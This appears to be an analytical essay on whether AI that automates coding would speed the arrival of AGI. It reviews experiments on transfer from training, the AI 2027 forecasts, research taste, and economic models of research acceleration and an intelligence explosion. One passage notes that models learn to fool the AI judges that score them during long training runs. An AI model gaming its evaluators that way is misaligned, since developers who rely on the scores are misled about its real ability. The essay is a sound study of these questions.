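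These results are harder to interpret than the averages suggest. Of two models trained with the same method, the one with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points outside its training subject, while the one with 14 billion gained 24. On one medical test, a model scored 3.3% before its training and 1.3% after it. The answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so guessing would get about a third of them right, and the model must have been failing at something more basic than medicine. Hu and colleagues also started their controlled runs with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it may have had less general skill left to gain than Qwen's base model did.

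Newer work on small models also suggests that coding is not the best place to start. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models that learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at judging code, but training on code did little to improve how they judged mathematics. The paper's explanation is that tests are a noisy measure of whether a program is correct, since a faulty program can pass a short list of them.

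*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also covers open-ended tasks, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring their answers. They improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with a program checking the results. But models trained with program-checked rewards soon stopped improving at open-ended tasks.

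A developer who wanted both kinds of ability would then do better to start with open-ended work, the reverse of Poolside's order. But each of these training runs took only 20 to 27 hours of one graphics chip's time. DeepSeek-AI found that models learn to fool such judges during long runs, so the advantage might not last in a run thousands of times larger.

### Habits of work in larger models

Exam questions leave out much of what an agent does in a long project, such as keeping track of requirements and checking its own work. In 2026, Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, ran two experiments on long tasks with much larger models.

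In the coding experiment, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave 1,700 tasks to Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. For changes to existing software, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{all requested checks}} & \text{if everything that worked before still works} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

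A solution that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature earned nothing. Partial credit helped with hard tasks. If the model made eight attempts at a task that it completed 5% of the time, all eight would fail about two-thirds of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward.

The trained model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on all six coding and command-line benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge collected the training tasks. On one of them, which involves building complete systems that can take hours, the model's success rate rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, although its training included no tasks that long.

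Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training. The original model often built most of a feature but missed a requirement. Half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the relevant tests. The trained model checked its work more independently. When it had to write a decompressor and had no existing program to compare it with, it first wrote a compressor to make its own test files, although none of the training tasks involved compression.

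An accountant or a lawyer also has to meet every requirement and check the result. But all six benchmarks measured work with code or a command line, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became any better at accounting or contract work.

Surge's other experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to coding. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

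The model had developed similar habits. The share of software attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and its solutions added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. One office task was to find every history book in a library's catalogue. The original model worked from a partial extract of 44 books and did not check whether the extract was complete. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors.

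Both experiments used SWE-Bench Pro. Training on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks raised Kimi's score by 4.7 points, while training on 363 office tasks raised Qwen's by 5.8. The comparison overstates the benefit of office work, because Qwen started much lower and was also trained on 3,000 examples from a stronger model before its reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues ran their experiment only once and did not train a second copy on coding tasks. Still, if checking one's work is the habit that carries over, a model can also learn it from spreadsheets, which supports transfer but weakens the case for putting coding first.

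### Doing other work through code

An agent can also use its coding skill outside software. When a model uses a calendar or a database, it writes a short structured request full of braces, colons and quotation marks, and one missing bracket can make the request fail. Code in pretraining probably helps the model format these requests correctly. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that such patterns are common in code and rare in prose, so a model that has read a lot of code is more likely to get them right.

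The software around a coding agent is also easy to adapt to office work. The agent reads a file, writes a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It can follow the same loop in an office if it has access to spreadsheets and email. In Surge's office experiment, the model used such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other programs.

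Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a command line. A version released in July 2026 has tasks in seven fields, including software, science, hardware and media. Kimi K2.7 Code attempted these tasks with the same simple agent program it used for software repairs. It solved 1 of 74 before Surge's training and 8 of 66 afterwards, so the program could be used in other fields, but the model was not yet reliable in them.

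By November, OpenAI's office product, ChatGPT Work, included an agent for analysing data. At least one customer found the agent not accurate enough, according to a report by The Information that AIAIAI.FYI summarises on its *Developer tools* page. To reduce guessing about business data, OpenAI was building Athena, a platform where agents would record a company's definitions and rules for other agents to reuse.

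Data analysis consists largely of writing short programs, but a strong coding model may not excel at it, because the difficulty is often in knowing what to calculate. A company might count a sale when the customer orders, when the goods leave the warehouse or when the money arrives, and a program can total sales by any of these definitions without an error.

In one simple case from the comparison of Qwen's work before and after its office training, the model had to calculate how often clicks on a home page led to views of a shop. The original model divided the clicks by the views and got rates above 100%. Its output described this as strange, but it continued. The trained model divided the views by the clicks. Both versions could write working code, but the original model misinterpreted the numbers.

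This kind of judgement matters even more when negotiating or deciding which product to cancel, and there is little evidence so far that practice at coding develops it.

### Whether the results hold at the frontier

A supporter of Poolside's view can object that most of these experiments used models too small to show the effect. The largest model Hu and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Size could matter because a habit is useful only if the model has the knowledge to apply it. Learning to test its guesses would do little for a small model's diagnoses if it had learned little about diseases, but it could help a frontier model a lot, because that model has been trained on a great deal of medical text. Ritchie and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result came from training that made the model better at using knowledge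 it already had.

So far, the trend with size does not support the objection. When Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models of the same family, the larger ones gained more in the subjects they were trained on, but that advantage carried over less well to other subjects. Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-offs in dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with one and five billion parameters. Both studies used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and the trillion-parameter experiment, which is closer in size, measured only coding and command-line work. A fair test would be to train a frontier model on software alone and then give it legal, medical and office tasks.

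Frontier models offer some indirect evidence. By late 2026 their developers had given them an enormous amount of practice at software, and they were still perhaps two years behind in open-ended work. Their scores already include any benefit that carried over from that practice, so the gap might have been wider without it, though only the developers could check. But for transfer alone to halve the time between an automated coder and AGI, further coding practice would have to improve other work far more than it has in any of these experiments.

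## The argument that automated coding leads to AGI through AI research

Practice at coding seems to improve other abilities too little to bring AGI much closer, so the coding thesis has to rely mainly on research acceleration. On this view, AI systems take over the coding at an AI company, then the research itself, and the research produces the abilities that AI still lacks. The argument needs five premises:

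1. AI systems will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company while they are still weak at much other work.
2. Automated coding will make AI research much faster.
3. AI systems will then develop research taste to match the best human researchers, so the research can continue without people.
4. Automated research will produce AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks.
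5. This will happen well before developers would have reached AGI through broad gains.

If coding were not a bottleneck in AI research, an automated coder would do little more than save a company some salaries. If automated research could not supply abilities such as learning a job over several months, the company would have an excellent AI researcher that still couldn't manage a hospital's purchasing. The last premise is easy to overlook, but it could be false even if the first four were true. Suppose automated research produces AGI in 2031, but larger models and more training data would have produced it in 2032 anyway. The lead in coding would then have brought AGI forward by only a year.

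A person who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance, so they can think every step is likely and still expect the argument to fail.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. According to Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, the company first extends existing techniques to build reliable software agents, and by January 2027 it has automated research engineers. It runs hundreds of thousands of copies of them, each many times faster than a human researcher. By June, people no longer contribute to the research. By September, AI systems do all of it, and progress is 50 times faster than in 2025.

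The scenario was never the group's central forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author with a later median suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

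The title of *AI 2027* annoyed some readers. A critic in *comments on ai 2027* argued that the warning would look false just before people needed it, because the forecasters' own medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. A reply explained that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

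### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the methods behind the scenario with a single model of AI progress. Its first stage predicts when an automated coder will arrive. The group extends METR's time horizons into the future, guesses how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and adjusts the forecast for three possibilities. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI assistance may speed up research before coding is fully automated, which would bring the date forward. Successive doublings of the horizon may also become easier, because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

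The third adjustment makes a large difference. Suppose the horizon is two hours and the first doubling takes four months. With steady doubling, it reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after ten doublings, or 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

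The model applies this calculation to effective compute rather than directly to calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, so a method that gets the same results from a tenth of the computing power counts the same as having ten times as many chips. The model can therefore represent a period in which chip supplies grow slowly but methods improve quickly.

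Kokotajlo found that switching to steady doubling, with his other assumptions unchanged, delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, moved the forecast back to 2030. He was also unsure how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. The benchmark data alone can't settle how the horizon will grow or how long it must be.

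The second stage runs from the automated coder to what the group calls a superhuman AI researcher. Its length depends partly on how much automated coding speeds up research, which depends on how short the company is of compute for experiments. It also depends on how good AI systems' research taste is when the automated coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves. The group had little direct evidence about taste, so it estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. It also assumed that fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste tend to go together.

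In the third stage, AI systems do all the research and improve themselves. The group asks whether better taste alone, with no extra chips or better coding, could make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so an unlimited number would fit into about three years and four months if intelligence had no upper limit. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings do get faster. (Actual takeoffs in the model are quicker than these figures suggest, because the company also keeps adding chips.)

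Better coding matters less and less during this stage because the company can't run all the experiments its AI systems could write. So even in the most detailed version of the coding view, most of the progress after coding starts the process depends on research taste.

The group defines the milestones by what each system could do if it appeared in the present day:

| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
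| Automated coder | Using 5% of the company's computing power, codes as productively alone as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Meets the standard above and, with 1% of the computing power, matches a staff whose researchers all have the taste of the best one |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
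| Top-expert-dominating AI | Could automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Despite the name, people might still be able to improve an automated coder's work, because the standard compares AI working alone with people working alone.

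The group admits that its modeling of the step to top-expert-dominating AI, its version of AGI, is very rough, since the model mainly tracks how well AI systems can automate and speed up AI research. An AGI date from this model therefore assumes that research progress will produce the missing abilities, and is not independent evidence that it will.

The model also doesn't directly test whether the lead in coding saves much time. That would require an estimate of when AGI would have arrived without the lead. The older method behind *AI 2027* came closer to providing one. For each gap between milestones, the group estimated how long human researchers would take to close it, then how much AI systems would speed them up. If human researchers would need eight years to get from an automated coder to AGI, and AI doubled their average pace, it would take four. The coding thesis requires the lead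 in coding to halve the remaining time, so the lead has to make progress at least twice as fast, on average, all the way to AGI.

### How the forecasts changed

The group has revised its dates repeatedly. These are the medians of its two most prominent forecasters:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
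| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first row uses a higher standard than the next three. A superhuman coder had to be as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

The December 2025 delay came more from changes to the model than from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out. The remaining two came from slower expected growth in computing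 power and staff, and from revised settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

Part of the two-year delay from the smaller speed-up estimate came from correcting a mistake. In the old model, if AI doubled the research effort, progress stayed twice as fast forever, even though further improvements become harder to find.

By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

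$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. If the starting uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the same formula would give about 33 months. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, it would give about 13.

In the full model, forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The forecasters also disagreed widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

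The group also checked its original scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Second Thoughts objected that the average was misleading because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's acceleration of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, but revenue is weak evidence about research speed, because many customers could pay for coding agents that did little for AI research.

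The scenario also seems to have overestimated how long AI systems can work unaided. Naam found that its time horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 111 and 114 times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. This matters for the first premise because an automated coder has to handle a company's real projects, not just benchmark tasks.

In November 2026, by contrast, the forecast for research acceleration proved too low. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a result less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive forecast.

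They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new acceleration estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to show a slower pace in May.

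This is a large revision to base mainly on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same throughout that range, the factor due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. A factor of 1.2 would have surprised the forecasters much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely.

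Changing estimates of how much AI speeds up research have therefore been the largest single cause of the biggest revisions to the forecast. A lower estimate moved the forecast date about two years later in December 2025, and a higher one moved it earlier in November 2026.

### Opposite conclusions from incremental progress

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argue, without using a simulation, that AI can speed up AI research. They accept that the field has had a few great ideas, such as the transformer, but these arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from the cycle of enlarging and repairing systems that Clark described elsewhere, and Claude is now very good at this work. They conclude that much of what advances AI can be automated.

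They don't think this requires AI systems to have good research taste. If choosing directions is only a few percent of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more projects. The future they considered most likely is one where AI development becomes substantially automated but people still set the direction and judge the results. So their main argument supports faster research, and full automation is a separate possibility.

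Even if AI research is incremental, it may be hard to automate, because a small improvement can still take a lot of judgement. For example, an engineer with a failing training run might spend two weeks working out which of a hundred unusual results mattered, then fix the run by changing one line. An AI system that could make the change but not find the cause would save very little time.

Supporters of the broad view also observe that AI progress comes in small steps. Hanson and Ng see this as a reason to expect gradual, piecemeal progress, whereas Clark and Favaro see the steps as work that AI can take over.

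The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI research can supply the abilities that AI systems still lack. Suppose these systems need another 1,000 small improvements to reach AGI. If engineers can make all of them on an AI company's computers, automating the company's research speeds up all of them. If 700 depend on information from elsewhere, such as how hospital buyers deal with unreliable suppliers, automation speeds up only the other 300.

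Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will fully automate research early, because they think research requires most of the abilities that other work does. But they could accept everything Clark and Favaro say about partial automation and still expect AGI to take a long time. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about the November forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's findings are evidence that AI research is accelerating, but not that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become good at everything else.

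### Which parts of AI research are coding?

An automated coder would speed up research most if most of the work were writing code. Job descriptions don't help much in checking whether it is. The O*NET survey lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

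Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories, covering the research cycle at a leading AI company. One category, running systems, consists of monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping released models reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to use a training recipe on a larger scale.

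It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

An automated coder would not score 5 on every item in the list. In monitoring a training run, it could write software to detect faults and make repairs that someone had specified. But someone also has to notice when a score has fallen because the test is faulty rather than because the model has got worse. Deciding whether to scale up a training recipe may involve no new code, and a wrong decision could waste weeks of computing time. The taxonomy is therefore a reason not to treat AI research as a branch of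 software engineering, and to model research taste separately, as the AI Futures Project does.

But it doesn't rule out a large acceleration. An AI system rated 4 on most tasks could save researchers a great deal of time without replacing them. Its average rating would be a poor guide to how much time it saved. If AI scored 4 on all of 60 tasks, people would supervise everything but do little of the work themselves. If it scored 5 on 48 tasks and 0 on the other 12, the average would also be 4, but people would have to do those 12 entirely without AI, and research might move only as fast as they could do them. Anthropic has already had a mild version of this problem, when Claude was writing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

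Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and doesn't know which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may also become unnecessary. For example, human researchers write memos to share their main findings, but AI systems might communicate in other ways. A list of researchers' current tasks could therefore overstate what an automated laboratory would need to do.

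The taxonomy is still a better check on research automation than coding benchmarks alone. Epoch AI notes that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear measure of success. An AI system that can do the first may be far from able to do the second.

### Will research taste follow?

There are good reasons to doubt that coding skill leads to research taste. Checking a research direction takes far longer than running a program's tests. It may require weeks of work and a lot of computing power, and a bad result might mean only that someone carried out a good idea badly. AI systems therefore can't get nearly as much practice at judging research directions as at coding, and the training experiments so far give little reason to think that coding practice would make up for it.

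Clark and Favaro report that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, for both engineering and research. They also accept that more data and computing power might not give models the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress could stall until someone had a new idea about how to build them.

Proponents reply that research taste may be an ordinary ability that models are bad at for a while and then learn. Models once struggled to explain jokes or work out what other people were thinking, and later improved at both. On this account, taste only has to keep improving as models get better, whether or not the improvement comes from coding.

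Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time.

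The models were compared with choices that Anthropic had picked because they could have been better. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision in a project resembled one set or the other, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the decisions resembled the first set. The improvement between November and April is therefore more informative than the 64% success rate. It suggests that models are getting better at spotting unpromising directions, but not that they could direct a research programme.

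Preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August are more favourable to the reply. According to the AI Futures Project, they put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans on research taste, and Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable results, and Halstead limited the claim to such tasks. The result on METR's test-design task, which has no answer key, was much less favourable.

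Kokotajlo expects AI's coding and research taste to improve at roughly the same time. In his version of the model, which he calls a reasonable guess on this point, AI has about as much taste as the median researcher at an AI company by the time it makes coding about ten times as fast. If he is right, that would be enough for an early superhuman AI researcher, but coding may not have caused the improvement in taste, because larger models and better training data could improve both.

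AI systems' research taste has probably improved enough to make the third premise plausible over the next few years, though the evidence is weakest for the decisions that matter most, such as which problems a laboratory should work on. Even if AI systems match the best researchers, we should credit the lead in coding only with the time it saved. For example, if they reach that level in 2028 because of larger training runs, and coding agents made those runs possible three months sooner, the credit is for those three months.

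## How much faster coding speeds up AI research

Coding agents can save a research team only the time it would otherwise spend on code. The team still has to choose what to test, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. Several groups have modelled how much this limits the speedup in research, and their results range from a modest gain to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

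### Coding as part of the work

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes a share $p$ of the time and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those five weeks shrink to half a week and the project takes 5.5 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast coding, the project would take five weeks, so the speedup can't exceed 2. Extending AI to another tenth of the work would help more than speeding up coding further. If AI did 60% of the work ten times faster, the project would go about 2.2 times as fast.

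Thomas Kwa of METR used the limiting form of this law, $1/(1-f)$, in the simpler timelines model published in February 2026. Here $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and those tasks take almost no time once automated. Kwa guessed that in January 2026 $f$ was between a quarter and a half, which gives a labour speedup of 1.33 to 2 times.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If code took almost no time to write, researchers might choose projects that need a lot of code, and the speedup would be larger. It would be smaller if they had to spend more time reviewing the AI's code.

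Economists call the slow parts of such a process "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) modelled an economy in which every task is essential and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. In their preliminary simulation, automation speeds up economic growth for at least 75 years, but compared with no acceleration, output is only 4% higher after 20 years and 19% higher after 40.

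Those percentages don't apply to an AI company, since much of the economy's work is physical and far from automated. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over, and they expect the numbers to change. Their more useful result here is historical: if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, nearly all the later growth in productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) would have disappeared, even though existing machines kept improving. By the same logic, an AI company that has automated its coding would gain most from automating other tasks.

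*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. According to the paper, it is implausible that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, yet models that count only the quantity of labour imply this. A million copies of an automated coder with poor research taste would have the same problem as the students.

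### Labour and experiment compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research output $R$ depends on labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$, and both currently equal 1. The simplest way to combine them with equal weights is a Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = L^{1/2} K^{1/2}$$

If AI quadruples the labour and the company gets no more chips, research output doubles, because output grows with the square root of labour ($4^{1/2} = 2$). With a hundred times the labour, output rises tenfold.

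This function allows labour to make up for any shortage of chips, given enough of it. A more general one has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which determines how easily one input can replace the other:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.7, the inner exponent is about −0.43 and the outer one about −2.33. As labour grows, $L^{-0.43}$ shrinks toward zero and only the compute term is left, so with $K = 1$ the most the company can get is

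$$R_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-2.33} = 2^{2.33} \approx 5$$

At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which has no maximum. Above 1, extra labour is more useful still.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.7 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 4 times | 1.81 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 10 times | 2.41 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
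| 100 times | 3.72 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.04 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The maximum increase in research output is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 16 at 0.8 and by 512 at 0.9. The maximum also depends on the weights. Kwa assumed that labour's share was between 12% and 35%. If it is 25%, unlimited labour at an elasticity of 0.7 only doubles output, and in the Cobb-Douglas case four times the labour gives 1.4 times the output.

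In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett base their doubts about research acceleration on this kind of limit. They accept that a "software-only singularity" (runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips) might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think research also needs data from experiments. They found no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used the one between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. They calculate that at this value the runaway improvement would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

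Factories are weak evidence about research laboratories, because a researcher can sometimes replace a large experiment with a cleverer small one, but a factory worker has no similar substitute for a machine. Erdil and Barnett also argue from research itself that experiments matter, since experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown unusually fast in AI, at three to four times a year. But AI companies' staff grew quickly too, so it is hard to tell whether compute or staff drove the efficiency gains. They also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. Amdahl's law predicts this result even when chips are plentiful, because the gains stay small until AI can do most of the work.

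Erdil and Barnett concede that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or higher. Their conclusion that a software-only singularity is unlikely "by default" is a reasonable guess if one has to extrapolate from other industries.

### Ideas get harder to find

Extra research doesn't produce progress at a constant rate, because researchers usually find the easier improvements first. A common model of this, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies, is

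$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, which rises when a company can reach the same ability with less computing power, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. At $\lambda = 0.5$, four times the research effort only doubles the rate of progress. For a similar reason, Naam (2026) doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. The exponent $\phi$ is below 1 if each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

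The two exponents combine into the return to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

In the long run, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency $r$ times. Suppose AI systems have fully replaced human researchers and labour is the only input. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if

$$r > 1$$

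and slows down if $r$ is below 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1.25$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With $r = 0.8$, each takes 19% longer.

Scarce compute makes the condition stricter. In the Cobb-Douglas case, Whitfill and Wu's condition is equivalent to $r$ exceeding 1 divided by labour's share, which is 2 with equal weights and 4 if labour's share is a quarter. If the elasticity is below 1, software can't improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips unless $\phi$ is above 1, in which case human researchers could have caused this without AI.

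To estimate $r$, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have tripled each year, so

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

Other published estimates give very different values of $r$. One puts the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Another puts the yearly gain from all stages of training at ten times. If research effort triples, these figures make $r$ about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. Research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

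In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the feedback loop. They compared software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort, which would make $r$ greater than 1. But counting only people can overstate $r$. If software efficiency triples while staff double, $r$ is about 1.6. If experiment compute also grew 3.3-fold and counts for half of the research input, $r$ falls to about 1.2.

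All these estimates also assume that researchers could have made the same progress without ever-larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent improvements help large models much more than small ones. If this is true of AI in general, better methods will eventually be of little use without more training compute. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers wanted large models, in which case they might find different improvements if chips became scarce.

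### How much time a limited speedup saves

The coding thesis doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because a limited speedup could also halve the time left until AGI if AGI is close.

Suppose research effort would have tripled every year anyway, and that AI makes it five times as large at every date, the maximum in the equal-weights case at an elasticity of 0.7. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0$, so that $r = 1$, software efficiency at first improves five times as fast. Software that would have taken two and a half years to develop arrives in about 1.2 years, less than half the time. But software that would have taken ten years still takes eight and a half. The time saved can never exceed

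$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 3} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

because five times the effort is what the company would have had about a year and a half later.

The most time AI could save falls to about eight months if training compute quadruples every year and contributes to AI's abilities in the same way as software efficiency. It rises to four years if training compute stays fixed and research effort would otherwise have grown by only 50% a year.

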